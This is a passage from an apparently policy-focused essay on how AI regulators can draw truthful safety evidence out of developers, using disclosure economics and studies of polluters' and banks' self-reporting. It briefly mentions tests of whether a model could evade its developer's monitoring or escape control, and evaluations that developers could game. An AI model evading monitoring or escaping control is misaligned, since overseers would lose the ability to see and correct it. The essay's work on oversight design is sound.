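If q = 0.5, half of all developers have evidence. If the agency began by assigning silent developers a score of 0.5, developers with evidence below 0.5 would hide it, and the true average of the silent group would be 0.417. Once the agency lowered its guess to 0.417, developers between 0.417 and 0.5 would publish, and the average would fall to about 0.414 and settle there. The developers without evidence keep it from falling further, which helps those hiding bad results. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) describes a similar case, in which firms with bad results "ride on the coattails" of the ones that don't know.

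| Chance that a developer has evidence (q) | Score below which it hides the evidence (t) | Share of all developers that are silent | Share of silent developers that are hiding something |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 32% | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |
| 1 | 0 | 0% | None |

When q is 0.5, the agency treats any silent developer as if its score were 0.41. A developer that knows its score is 0.1 therefore gains by staying silent, while an honest developer that has not tested is underrated, because its expected score is 0.5. As q rises and more developers have evidence, a smaller share of them can gain by hiding it, but a silent developer is more likely to be hiding a bad result. At q = 0.9, about two-thirds of silent developers are doing so.

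A developer therefore benefits from being able to say "We have not tested that", provided nobody can check. The claim is hardly believable about hacking ability in general, since frontier developers routinely test for that, but it is much more believable about one saved version of an internal model on one kind of network. A developer can thus make its claim of ignorance more plausible by reading a question narrowly. The agency would do better to ask for every test the developer has run on any version, because the developer certainly has an answer to that.

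Polinsky and Shavell assume that a firm could not hire an independent auditor to certify that it hasn't tested, because a private auditor has no way to discover what the firm knows, while the state can take testimony under oath and issue subpoenas. But AI tests use computing power and produce logs, so inspectors or embedded evaluators who could search those records would often be able to tell which developers had tested. If those developers stayed silent, regulators could again infer that the results were bad, as in Grossman's case. This is a strong argument for letting someone see a developer's records as well as its reports.

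### When disclosure is expensive

A developer with good results may still keep quiet if publishing them would help its rivals or show attackers how a safeguard works. Robert Verrecchia analyzed losses of this kind in 1983. In the safety example, suppose that every developer has evidence but loses the equivalent of 0.1 points by publishing it. If developers below t stay silent, their average score is t/2. A developer at t gets t − 0.1 by publishing and t/2 by keeping quiet. These are equal when t is 0.2, so everyone below 0.2 stays silent. If the loss rose to 0.5, nobody would publish.

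An agency can make disclosure less damaging to a developer by keeping the answer confidential. American freedom-of-information law, for example, exempts trade secrets and confidential business information from release. Developers will therefore probably tell an agency more in a private filing than in a public docket, even if their reasons for caution are innocent. But a developer with bad results fears most that the agency will act on them, and confidentiality does not prevent that.

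### Claims that nobody can check

All these results assume that a firm can prove what it says. Dye (1986), in *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures*, defended this assumption for company managers on the grounds that they learn about their firms through reading and drafting budgets. A developer's test logs are documents too. But its judgment that a safeguard is "robust", or that a risk is "acceptable", is closer to the claim in Grossman's example of a doctor who says he is the best ulcer specialist in the world, which isn't detailed enough for anyone to verify.

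Economists call a claim "cheap talk" when making it has no direct consequences for the speaker and nobody can check it. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that such claims can convey less the further apart the two sides' interests are. Suppose a developer wants the agency to believe that its model is 0.1 points safer than it is, but no more, because a serious accident would hurt the developer too. If the agency took exact scores at face value, a developer whose model scored 0.5 would claim 0.6. The agency would learn to subtract 0.1, the developer would then claim 0.7, and soon the agency could no longer learn anything from exact scores.

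The developer can credibly say at most whether its score is "low", meaning below 0.3, or "high", meaning above it. The agency will treat these as average scores of 0.15 and 0.65. A developer exactly at 0.3 wants the agency to believe 0.4, which is equally far from both averages, so it has no reason to prefer either word. Developers below 0.3 prefer to say "low" and those above it prefer "high". If the developer wanted to exaggerate by 0.25 points or more, even these two words would tell the agency nothing. A developer that always wants to look as safe as possible also can't convey anything by talk alone.

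That is a reason to doubt the value of a report that contains only conclusions. An agency that reads "we assessed this risk and found it acceptable" learns something only if the developer partly shares the agency's interests or if someone can examine the data.

Grossman suggests that sellers can also make such claims believable by promising compensation if things go wrong. Car buyers can't easily judge how well a manufacturer built a car, but they can see whether it breaks down. A lawyer who charges $10,000 for winning and $1,000 for losing doesn't need to explain every past case. A developer could similarly accept liability for damage that its model causes. An agency would learn less about the worst risks this way, because a company can't pay more for a catastrophe than its assets cover, and victims of a cyberattack may never learn which model the attackers used.

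### Making concealment unprofitable

A legal duty to report doesn't rely on the agency's reading of silence. It relies on the fear of punishment. A firm that weighs only money will report honestly if

probability of detection × penalty > gain from hiding.

If a developer would gain $200 million by hiding a dangerous result, perhaps by releasing its model three months earlier, a fine capped at $1 million per violation, as in California, could not deter it. Even if the developer were certain to be caught, one violation would cost it only 0.5% of its gain, and the authorities would have to prove 200 separate violations to take all of it. A fine of 3% of annual turnover, the European maximum, would be $900 million for a developer with turnover of $30 billion. Hiding would then be unprofitable if the chance of detection exceeded 200/900, or about 22%.

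That threshold is lower if detection also eliminates the gain, for instance if the regulator takes the model off the market before it has earned anything. The developer then keeps its $200 million only if it escapes detection, and the required chance of detection falls to about 18%. But the original threshold assumes the agency would impose the maximum fine. If the agency usually settled for a third of that, detection would have to be about three times as likely.

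The larger European fine therefore still depends on someone finding the hidden result. At a 5% chance of detection, a $900 million fine has an expected cost of only $45 million, and it would have to be $4 billion to deter. An agency that receives summaries and can't see the data behind them may well detect fewer than 5% of hidden results, though nobody can measure this directly because undetected cases can't be counted.

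Under the American law on toxic chemicals, a company that failed to report a required study risked fines of up to $25,000 a day for each violation, according to Coglianese and colleagues. One missing study could cost about $9 million a year. Companies nevertheless held back the 11,000 studies that they later handed over under the amnesty. Some said that the rules had been unclear, so not every missing study was deliberately concealed. But if the companies had expected the agency to find the studies, they would have had a strong reason to ask what the rules meant.

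Coglianese and colleagues note that a firm that often needs an agency's approval risks closer scrutiny and slower decisions, as well as financial penalties, if it is caught. They also expect penalties to work better when they fall on the people who make the firm's decisions. Congress took that approach in 2002, after a series of accounting scandals, when it required chief executives to certify company filings personally. A chief executive who would hardly notice a $1 million fine on the company might hesitate to sign a false statement.

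### Why a duty to disclose can discourage testing

The discussion so far has taken a developer's evidence as given, but in practice the developer chooses whether to look for it. Polinsky and Shavell show that a duty to disclose can weaken a firm's reason to look. In their model, firms can pay to learn how much harm their products will cause, and customers buy less of a product they think is harmful. Under a voluntary rule, a firm can publish good results and withhold bad ones. Under a mandatory rule, it must publish both, so testing is worth less to it and fewer firms pay for a test.

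In the safety-score example, suppose that a developer's payoff equals the score the agency assigns it, and that half of all developers have evidence. Without a duty to disclose, a developer that hasn't tested gets 0.414. A developer that tests gets its true score or 0.414, whichever is higher. That averages 0.586, so the test is worth 0.172. With a perfectly enforced duty, the agency knows that a silent developer has no results and gives it 0.5. A developer that tests also gets 0.5 on average, so the test is worth nothing. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, testing keeps some value under the duty because a firm can adjust its price to what it learns, but always less than under the voluntary rule.

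They conclude that either rule can be better for society. Under the voluntary rule, more firms test and publish good news, which leads people to buy safe products they would otherwise have avoided. That advantage should matter less to an agency looking for dangerous abilities, because it needs the bad news, which stays hidden under a voluntary rule.

There is also reason to think that AI developers would keep testing. Polinsky and Shavell assume that a firm decides how carefully to make its product before it learns the test result, so it can't use a bad result to fix the product. AI developers do use tests to repair their safeguards. They also need to know what their models can do in order to sell them. The disincentive to test probably matters most for tests with little commercial use, such as those of whether an internal model could evade its developer's monitoring. California's duty to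 summarize "any assessment" of internal risk could discourage those tests, unless a developer's published framework commits it to running them.

Polinsky and Shavell agree that mandatory disclosure would be better if a government could also make testing compulsory and perfectly control how much firms do. They doubt that it can, because regulators know too little. For example, American rules required bicycle makers to test brakes with a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one, and did not require them to test how long the brake cables would last. Mattress makers had to test resistance to a flame for 30 minutes but not for longer, and did not have to test whether the smoke was poisonous.

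A required AI test would have the same weakness. The rule would have to specify the model version, the tasks and the computing budget, and a developer that didn't want bad news could do only what the rule required. A model may fail a hacking task on a small token budget but complete it on a larger one. Officials can raise the budget once they know this, but they can't write a test for an ability that nobody has thought of. Compulsory testing therefore answers the objection well for known dangers but badly for unexpected ones. Testing by outsiders goes further because it doesn't depend on the developer's curiosity, though outsiders still need to be given the right model.

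The agency could instead assume the worst about anything untested. In the example, it would give every silent developer a score of 0. Developers with evidence would then publish it, and a test would be worth 0.5 points instead of nothing. Drug approval works roughly like this, since a company that submits no trial data can't sell its drug. But the agency will hold back some safe products whose makers can't afford the tests. A firm also has more reason to leave out a bad result when its whole product depends on the application, as Eli Lilly's omission of overseas deaths suggests.

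Under strict liability, a firm pays for all the harm its product causes, however careful it was. Polinsky and Shavell find that the two disclosure rules then have the same effect, because customers who expect full compensation don't need to know the risk, while the firm still wants to know it to set its prices. Like Grossman's warranty, this works only if the firm can pay. Strict liability also deals with harm after it happens, whereas an agency worried that a model could disable a power grid wants to know beforehand.

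### How regulators can draw information from reluctant firms

In *Seeking Truth for Power*, Coglianese, Zeckhauser and Parson look at the problem from the agency's side. They point out that a firm is rarely the only one keeping a secret. If one tobacco company reveals the dangers of cigarettes, its rivals suffer too, so the whole industry has to keep quiet. An agency can therefore look for the firm most likely to disclose.

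They illustrate this with a game between two firms. Each gets 10 if both stay silent and 6 if both talk. If only one talks, it gets 8 and the other gets 0. Both do best by staying silent if each trusts the other to do the same, but a firm that sees more than a one-in-four chance of its rival talking should talk too. Now suppose one firm would get 11 from talking alone, because new rules would hurt its rival more. It does better by talking whatever its rival does, and the rival, expecting this, talks too. A regulator can sometimes create such a payoff by treating a cooperative firm more favorably.

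The S.C. Johnson Wax Company broke with its industry in this way in the 1970s, when other makers of aerosol sprays were opposing a ban on chlorofluorocarbons, propellant gases that damage the ozone layer. Johnson had developed water-based propellants twenty years earlier, and its announcement that it would stop using chlorofluorocarbons showed officials that a ban was feasible. An AI developer with unusually good safeguards might have a similar reason to show regulators what is possible, but it would have less reason to reveal a danger that its models shared with those of its competitors.

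Firms that disclose information can also suffer for it. A former executive told Coglianese and colleagues that after his company cooperated with regulators, competitors occasionally tried to hold up its new construction projects. The tobacco company Liggett released documents about the industry's efforts to cover up the dangers of smoking, then asked for special treatment in the industry's legal settlement. The other companies united against it, and Liggett didn't get special treatment. Employees who speak up risk even more, which is why American nuclear regulators forbid plant operators to punish workers who report violations or to buy their silence in a settlement.

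Coglianese and colleagues distinguish finding firms that already have a reason to talk from giving other firms a reason. They rate voluntary requests as good for the first and poor for the second, and mandatory disclosure as the reverse. Only informal contact, such as phone calls and private meetings, gets a high rating for both. The ratings are their own judgments, and the payoffs in their game are illustrative. But they cite William West's study of sixteen proposed rules that agencies changed before adopting them. New facts from public comments had substantially influenced only one, while informal political processes had changed fourteen. Those processes include political pressure as well as the exchange of facts, so the study is better evidence that formal comments achieve little than that private conversations inform regulators well.

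They advise officials to start informally where time allows and compel disclosure later, when they know what to demand. In 2003, a tip from an insider led New York's attorney general to improper trading in mutual funds, and the federal securities regulator then ordered funds to hand over records. They also advise putting the same question to several sources, since a firm is less likely to slant its answer if a competitor or former employee might contradict it. Officials need not explain why they are asking. Most of the tobacco farmers who described their experimental crops to the Food and Drug Administration probably did not realize that they were helping it show how cigarette makers controlled nicotine.

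Coglianese and colleagues assume for most of their analysis that a firm either tells everything or says nothing. They acknowledge that this leaves out selective answers, which are the harder problem for an agency once a developer is talking to it. An official on friendly terms with a developer may hear more but may also be slower to suspect that something is missing.

The paper accepts that private contact can lead to capture, and proposes ways to limit the danger. An agency could keep records of its conversations confidential for three to five years and then publish them, and auditors could look for improper deals in the meantime. The agency would still have to justify any new rule with evidence on the public record. An official who learned of a hazard by telephone would need to establish it again openly, if necessary by ordering the firm to produce the documents.

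## Experiments on disclosure, auditors and inspections

Economists can test parts of this theory by changing the rules for randomly chosen people or firms and comparing them with the rest. Regulators tend to inspect firms they already suspect, so without random selection, differences between inspected and uninspected firms would partly reflect those suspicions. Of the four experiments below, one took place in a laboratory and three involved real companies and their regulators in India and Norway. None concerned AI, but two measured how much the information regulators received differed from what independent checks found.

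### How people read silence

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) used a simple game to test unravelling, the theory that a firm's silence reveals that it has bad news. A sender learns a number and either shows it truthfully to a receiver or says nothing. The receiver then guesses the number. The receiver earns more for a closer guess, while the sender earns more for a higher guess. In theory, receivers should take silence to mean the lowest possible number.

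In the experiment, senders disclosed favorable numbers and withheld unfavorable ones, and many receivers were not suspicious enough when senders disclosed nothing. The players also stated what they expected of each other. Senders' expectations were accurate on average, and how much they withheld depended strongly on those expectations, so they were knowingly exploiting receivers' leniency. Receivers also acted on their beliefs, but they overestimated the numbers that senders withheld.

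A regulator that makes this mistake could overrate developers that stay silent. Suppose every developer knows its score on the 0-to-1 safety scale, and the agency treats silence as a score of 0.4. Developers below 0.4 will keep quiet, and their true average will be 0.2. If the agency never lowers its guess, it will rate the silent developers twice as safe as they are on average, and they will have no reason to disclose their scores.

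Jin and colleagues found this excess trust when receivers did not get repeated feedback. A receiver who repeatedly learns what silent senders were hiding has a chance to correct the error. An AI regulator would seldom get that chance, because there are few developers to learn from and it may find out what a developer withheld only after an incident or a leak.

The players had little money at stake, and a professional regulator might be warier than they were. But the game was easier than a regulator's job in one respect, because every sender knew the number and silence always meant withholding it. A developer that says nothing may not have run the test. An agency could announce in advance how it will treat an unanswered question, so that it doesn't have to rely on its officials' intuition.

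### Auditors hired by the plants they audit

An agency can also require firms to pay for an outside check. Gujarat, a heavily industrial state in western India, has done this since 1996 for plants that could pollute heavily. An audit firm visits each plant for about a day in each of three seasons, measures pollutants in its air and water emissions, and sends a report to the plant and the state's Pollution Control Board.

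Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, although the rules were otherwise strict on paper. The Board had to recertify auditors every two years and could withdraw the certificate of any that filed inaccurate reports. A team could audit no more than 15 plants a year, and a firm could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found that plants under this system reported paying an average of 24,000 rupees (about $480) for an audit. A proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

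The researchers and the Board ran a two-year trial with 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. About half, chosen at random, came under new rules for 2009 and 2010. The researchers assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to recheck 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the audit. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the rechecks. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

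Towards the end, the engineers rechecked a sample of plants under the old rules without warning the auditors. The legal limit for particulates (soot and dust) in boiler chimneys was 150 milligrams per cubic meter. The auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded it, while the rechecks found that 59% did. Most of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. The rechecked readings did not cluster there, which suggests that the pattern didn't come from plants saving money by cleaning up just enough to comply.

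| Readings | Auditors' reports | Rechecks | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particulates at 75–100% of the limit, old rules | 73% | 19% | 54 points |
| Particulates at 75–100% of the limit, new rules | 39% | 14% | 25 points |
| All pollutants, within the limit, old rules | 85% | 56% | 29 points |
| All pollutants, within the limit, new rules | 67% | 62% | 5 points |

The figures for all pollutants are approximate because they combine an average with the study's regression estimates. They imply that the new rules eliminated about 80% of false reports of compliance. The old system also concealed some good results, since auditors reported fewer very low readings than the engineers found. Duflo and colleagues suggest that writing down a figure just under the limit was cheaper than measuring and documenting a very clean chimney.

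Fifteen audit firms worked under both sets of rules in 2010, and they reported more pollution at plants under the new rules. This makes it unlikely that the trial had just attracted more honest auditors. Plants under the new rules also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). The estimate falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 if the most extreme readings are capped, though the researchers give reasons to think those readings were genuine. The reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limits hardly changed.

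The trial tested the new rules as a package, so it can't show how much random assignment would achieve without central pay or rechecks. Some evidence suggests that the accuracy bonus and the rechecks both contributed. Reported pollution at plants under the new rules rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began, and auditors working under the old rules were more accurate when engineers had recently rechecked one of their plants. But the researchers did not randomize the timing of the bonus, and they regard the evidence on rechecks as tentative. They also warn that the benefits might shrink after two years, for example if the engineers began to collude with the auditors.

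The new auditing rules corrected many false reports but did not persuade more plants to file. Between 26% and 36% of plants, depending on the group and year, filed no audit, even though the penalty could be closure and the loss of water and electricity. Some had closed, changed their products or disputed that the rule applied to them, but the researchers also saw signs that especially dirty plants were choosing not to file.

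The Board adopted the trial's design in its guidelines in early 2015, according to GlobalDev, a blog on development research. The same conflict of interest arose again when plants in Surat installed continuous emissions monitors from vendors they had chosen and paid. The Board checked the monitors and found that they were recording incorrect measurements. Automatic logging of an AI developer's internal systems could have the same weakness if the developer picks the supplier and nobody checks the logs.

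### Sending inspectors to more plants

The same researchers tested whether the Board could learn more, and reduce pollution, by sending its own inspectors more often. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) describes the trial, which doubled the inspection rate for a randomly chosen group of plants and required the Board to assign the extra visits at random. Those plants complied only slightly more than the others.

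The likely explanation is that the extra inspectors went to the wrong plants. When the Board chose which plants to inspect, half of them received less than one inspection a year, while those it expected to be the dirtiest could receive ten. Randomly assigned visits found fewer extreme violators than the visits the Board chose. The Board saved its harshest penalties for extreme cases, as the auditor study had shown. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in under 10% of cases when a reading was less than 1.5 times the limit, and in more than 70% when a reading was over ten times the limit. An additional visit to a moderately dirty plant was therefore unlikely to lead to a severe penalty.

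Duflo and colleagues modeled how the Board picks its targets and how plants respond, to separate the effect of more visits from the effect of choosing plants at random. In their simulations, which depend on the model's assumptions as well as on the trial, inspections that the Board targeted reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. Even so, they found that the Board had poor information about pollution and that better monitoring would reduce emissions.

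This is evidence for the discretion that Wills wants AI supervisors to have. A frontier AI regulator could visit every developer it oversees, so the difficult choices would be which model versions and test logs to examine and which engineers to question. An inspector who picked training runs at random might spend most of a visit on uneventful ones. Inspectors could choose better targets by using the regulator's other sources of information, including reports, computing records and tips from employees.

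An agency that only follows its suspicions will keep missing whatever its sources fail to mention. A firm could also learn which signs attract inspectors and avoid showing them. A random sample may find fewer violations, but it lets the agency estimate how much it is missing elsewhere. The rechecks in the auditor trial worked this way because the engineers' job was to measure the accuracy of everyone's reports, not to find the worst plants. An AI regulator could reserve a few checks on each visit for records chosen at random.

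### The same form, filled in by the firm or by an official

*Monitoring and enforcement of environmental regulations* (Telle 2012) reports a Norwegian experiment that directly compared firms' answers with inspectors' answers. In 2007, Norway's environmental protection agency began enforcing rules on hazardous substances in manufactured goods such as toys, electronics and construction products. About 2,000 firms imported such goods from Asia, and the agency knew little about how well they complied. It chose firms at random for different kinds of audit.

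Some firms received a form to complete and return, which the agency called a self-audit. The law required them to answer, so this was close to an information order. At other firms, an official visited and completed the form on site. Firms of the same type and size got identical forms, with questions about what the firm knew of the rules, what its products contained and how it handled hazardous waste. An agency official then read each form and recorded whether the firm had broken any rule. The forms did not show which kind of audit they came from, but the staff was small enough that an official might occasionally have recognized one.

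Between 2007 and 2010 the agency completed 420 self-audits and 114 on-site audits. It found violations at 30% of the firms that audited themselves and at 54% of those that officials visited. The agency had assigned the audits at random, so the two groups should have broken the rules about equally often. The self-audits therefore revealed about 44% fewer violators than visits would have. (The paper reports 80% fewer, but 80% is how much higher the on-site rate was than the self-audit rate.) Adjusting for the type of firm and the year widened the gap from 24 percentage points to 28.

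The questions were the same, so the difference must have come from who answered them and what that person could see. Telle interprets the difference as evasion but acknowledges that some firms may not have known the rules, and that the two methods may have detected different kinds of violation. The form is misleading to a regulator whether firms are dishonest or ignorant of the rules, though clearer guidance would help the ignorant ones more. AI developers have large legal teams and probably know the rules, but they may have far more to gain by leaving something out.

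The result can't be used to estimate how often AI developers hide things. The experiment covered one set of rules in one country, and the agency did not record how serious each violation was, so an importer who forgets a minor waste rule counts the same as one who conceals a toxic product. The true rate of violations is also unknown, since officials may have missed some during their visits too.

The agency audited many firms again the following year, so Telle could test whether an audit had a lasting effect. The agency found violations at 26% of the firms it had audited the year before, compared with 41% of the others. A visit reduced the next year's violation rate by about 70%, and a self-audit reduced it by about 30%. Most of the later audits were self-audits, however, so part of the improvement could have come from firms learning what to write. The effect remained when Telle controlled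 for the type of the later audit, but firms could still have become better at hiding violations in self-audits.

Warning firms that audits would become more frequent had no detectable benefit. The agency sent a randomly chosen group a letter announcing the increase and reminding them of their legal obligations. It later found violations at 41% of these firms and at 33% of those that had received no letter, a difference that could be due to chance. Telle suspects that firms expected a warning before any penalty, because the agency normally punished only those that failed to correct a violation after being warned. A firm could therefore wait until officials caught it and then comply. South Korea has promised AI companies a grace period before it fines them, which could encourage the same behavior.

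### Who should choose and pay AI evaluators

Site visits cost more than forms, so Telle suggests that agencies might require a consultant or accountant to approve firms' self-audits. The Gujarat trial shows what can go wrong if the firm hires the consultant. Legislators face this problem with AI as Illinois prepares for third-party audits and other governments consider similar systems.

In the main family of proposals, a government decides what safety outcomes it wants and licenses private bodies, called independent verification organizations, to certify that developers meet them. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield developed the idea as "regulatory markets", and the policy analyst Dean Ball has argued for a version called "private governance", which the nonprofit Fathom turned into model legislation. Supporters argue that legislators and agencies understand frontier AI less well than the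 labs do, and that rules written in advance can't keep up with it. They say private verifiers would work more closely with the technology, and competition would push them to keep their standards current.

AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes how federal and state lawmakers have taken up this idea. The federal FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, would require the largest developers to retain licensed verifiers to audit their risk management and report to federal overseers. Connecticut has enacted a pilot program that lets a state department approve up to five verifiers, whose certificates would help companies in court but not fully protect them from liability. California's SB 813, which failed this session, would have shielded certified developers from some lawsuits.

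The essay objects that developers would typically select and pay the verifiers under these schemes, which gives verifiers a financial reason to be lenient. Legal protection could strengthen that incentive, since a developer will pay more for a certificate that can defeat a lawsuit. The essay proposes making developers buy liability insurance instead. An insurer that underestimated a developer's risk would lose its own money when claims arrived, so it should want an accurate assessment.

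The Gujarat result counts against letting developers hire their own auditors, even licensed ones. Under the old rules, auditors already needed state certificates, faced limits on repeat business and could lose their right to work, yet 29% of their readings falsely showed compliance. But the same private firms became much more accurate once plants stopped choosing and paying them and somebody checked their work. That supports Hadfield's and Ball's belief that private bodies can do the job, provided a government changes how they get work. An agency could collect a fee from each developer, assign the verifier itself and have government testers repeat part of the evaluation.

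Concern for their reputations may not be enough to make developer-paid AI evaluators report reliably. Duflo and colleagues accept that reputation may work better in a market with only a few auditors, but they point out that the American financial audit and ratings industries were very concentrated and still did not produce reliable reports without oversight. Defenders of developer-paid auditing can also argue that frequent reassignment would waste what an evaluator had learned about a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where learning about a client is expensive, so the agency could appoint an evaluator for several years without letting the developer choose it.

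The trial supports the use of insurers only indirectly. Reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that assessors respond when their income depends on being right. An insurer's income would also depend on being right, but it could collect premiums for years before a rare catastrophe proved it wrong, and its losses would stop at the limit of the policy or of its capital. If developers could choose among insurers, they might also prefer one that asked few questions. And because an insurer needs accurate information for its own use, the agency would learn little from the price of a policy unless the law also gave it access to the insurer's findings.

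Gujarat's reforms also relied on an agreed measure, which AI evaluation largely lacks. Particulates have a legal limit in milligrams per cubic meter, and two competent teams can sample the same chimney by the same method. If their readings differ widely across many plants, somebody is probably misreporting. No comparable unit exists for the risk that a model will help with a cyberattack or escape its developer's control. Two honest evaluators may disagree about whether a safeguard is adequate, and a bonus for matching the results of a second evaluator could teach the first to predict the second's opinion instead of forming their own.

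Some parts of an AI evaluation can still be rechecked. An agency could rerun the evaluation with the same model version, tasks, tools and computing budget, then compare success rates. It would need many attempts, because results from small samples vary by chance. If a model's true success rate were 15%, an honest evaluator would see no successes in ten attempts about 20% of the time, and an honest rechecker would see three or more about 18% of the time. A result of zero against three would therefore not show whether the first evaluator was honest. With hundreds of attempts, a gap of 30 percentage points would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

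The evaluator would also need access to the right model. In Gujarat, plants knew the date of each audit in advance and could run their pollution controls harder that day, which is one reason the later rechecks were unannounced. An AI developer has more ways than a plant to arrange a favorable test, and experiments on model access suggest what evaluators might miss as a result. Assigned evaluators would therefore need a right of access that the developer could not restrict.

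The plants cleaned up because accurate reports had consequences. In the year before the trial, the Board had cut off the utilities of about 10% of the plants that filed audits. Duflo and colleagues expected plants to respond only if a truthful report would cost them more than reducing their pollution. An AI agency that appointed excellent evaluators but never acted on their findings might receive accurate reports of dangers that developers had little reason to fix.

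## Statistical traces of strategic reporting in pollution and banking

The trials in India and Norway depended on regulators who agreed to choose firms at random. Few do, so researchers usually have to look for slanted reports in existing records. Some compare what a firm reports with something it doesn't control, such as a satellite reading or a later loss. Others compare what happens when someone is measuring with what happens when no one is.

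### Cleaner air on the days that count

American counties must keep particulates below national limits. Many official monitors collect the particles on filters that technicians must retrieve and laboratories analyze, so the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) lets some of them run only one day in six. The EPA estimated in 1993 that this schedule costs about $21,000 a year per site, compared with $41,000 for daily monitoring. The agency publishes the calendar before each year begins, so anyone can look up when these monitors will run.

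Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, estimated pollution on the other five days from NASA satellite data on how much sunlight particles in the air block. Near 1,193 monitoring sites between 2001 and 2013, pollution was on average 1.6% higher on unmonitored days than on monitored ones, which is about as large as the usual difference between weekdays and weekends. Pollution did not differ significantly among the unmonitored days. The gap was more than 7% when a county's readings in the previous month had exceeded the annual limit, and there was no gap when they had been far below it.

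It is hard to think of another cause that would follow the same six-day cycle. The monitored day falls equally often on every day of the week, so ordinary working patterns can't explain the result. Zou found no gap at sites with daily monitoring, or around about 800 monitors that mostly followed the same calendar but measured pollutants with no legal limit. When the EPA's network lost 490 of the one-day-in-six sites, the gap around them closed because pollution rose on the days that would have been monitored and hardly changed on the others. This suggests that somebody had been holding pollution down when the monitors were running.

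It is less clear who lowers pollution on monitored days. The EPA judges whole counties rather than single factories, and local officials are better placed than factory managers to know when a county is close to its limit. Zou found that officials were about 10% more likely to issue public warnings on monitored days. These warnings ask people to drive less and save energy. Large gaps in pollution between monitored and unmonitored days were also more common where many people worked in wood-product manufacturing. Those plants run at about 60% of capacity, so they can move production from one day to another.

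Even if every monitor was accurate, the readings misled the EPA because they came from unrepresentative days. The days of an announced AI evaluation could be unrepresentative too. More frequent checks seem to help. At sites monitored one day in three, the gap between monitored and unmonitored days was under 0.3% and statistically indistinguishable from zero, although Zou found signs of gaming at those far from a daily monitor.

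Continuous logging would leave no monitoring schedule to work around, but someone could still switch off the log. *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (Mu, Rubin and Zou) tested whether more than 1,300 American pollution monitors tended to shut down on days when local governments had issued pollution alerts. One monitor in Jersey City sampled 33% less often on those days, and 14 metropolitan areas had clusters of monitors with a similar pattern. An AI regulator could run the same test on a developer's logs if it knew which periods the logs should cover.

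An outside operator may still report favorable results if it does other business with the party it monitors. *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, a 2026 conference paper, examines Chinese cities where assigned firms operate the air monitors. The assignments were unrelated to the cities' characteristics, yet pollution figures dropped around the time a city signed related contracts with its firm. An agency that assigns evaluators to AI developers would therefore also need to stop the evaluators from selling those developers other services.

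### Banks that estimate their own risk

Banking has the closest parallel to a developer that evaluates its own models. A bank must fund part of its business with shareholders' money, called capital, which absorbs losses before depositors and lenders do. Under the international Basel rules, riskier assets require more capital, and large banks may estimate the risk with their own statistical models once a supervisor has approved those models. A frontier developer likewise tests its own model and judges from the results whether it needs stronger safeguards or a later release. Both kinds of firm save money when they estimate a lower risk.

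A bank reports a "value at risk" for its trading business, the loss it expects to exceed on only one trading day in 100. In *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (2017), Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng counted the days when losses exceeded this figure, known as exceptions, at 16 large commercial banks in the United States, Canada and Europe. They had 497 quarterly observations from 2002 to 2013. If the reported figure is accurate, a bank should average about 0.63 exceptions in a quarter of 63 trading days. This holds however risky the bank's trades are, because riskier trades should also raise the reported figure.

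The banks averaged 0.54 exceptions, so their models looked sound overall. But exceptions became much more frequent after a bank lost capital, when raising more would have been hardest. When a bank's ratio of capital to assets fell by one standard deviation, it had 1.17 more exceptions in the next quarter. Begley and colleagues estimate that such a bank was understating its value at risk by about 20%.

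Detecting that takes data from many quarters or many banks. If daily results followed a bell curve, a bank whose figure was 20% too low would average about two exceptions a quarter, but an honest bank would also have two or more in about 13% of quarters.

The main rival explanation is that some banks had bad models. Banks that were least prepared for the financial crisis could have lost capital and had more exceptions without intending to mislead. Sudden market turbulence can also cause exceptions at honest banks. Global Trading's *JP Morgan slapped with capital penalty after banks lose $631m in VaR breaches* reports that exceptions at American banks reached their highest level since 2021 in the quarter of 2025 when new tariffs unsettled the markets. Begley and colleagues allowed for shocks that hit all banks in the same quarter and for lasting differences in skill between banks, but one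 bank's model can also deteriorate just as that bank loses capital.

They tried to rule this out by looking at how regulators penalize exceptions. A bank with five or more in a year has to defend its model and hold more capital. A bank with three or fewer in the past three quarters has more reason to be careful than one with four or more, which can expect the extra scrutiny anyway. Banks with four to eight averaged 2.38 exceptions in the following quarter, compared with 0.28 for those with three or fewer. Begley and colleagues argue that the quality of a model wouldn't change abruptly at that threshold. But this evidence is weaker than the link with capital, because only 24 observations fell in the higher group and a bank with a poor model would also tend to have one bad quarter after another.

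The penalty was weak. Regulators multiply the reported value at risk by 3 for a bank with up to four exceptions in a year, and Begley and colleagues list higher multipliers that reach 3.75 at eight exceptions and 4 at ten. If a bank understates its risk by 20% and has eight exceptions, its capital requirement is 0.8 × 3.75 = 3 times its true value at risk, the same as for an honest bank with few exceptions. With fewer than eight, its requirement is lower than the honest bank's, though it still faces extra scrutiny. The understatement also lowers the requirement immediately, while the penalty comes later, perhaps when capital is easier to raise.

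### Different estimates for the same borrower

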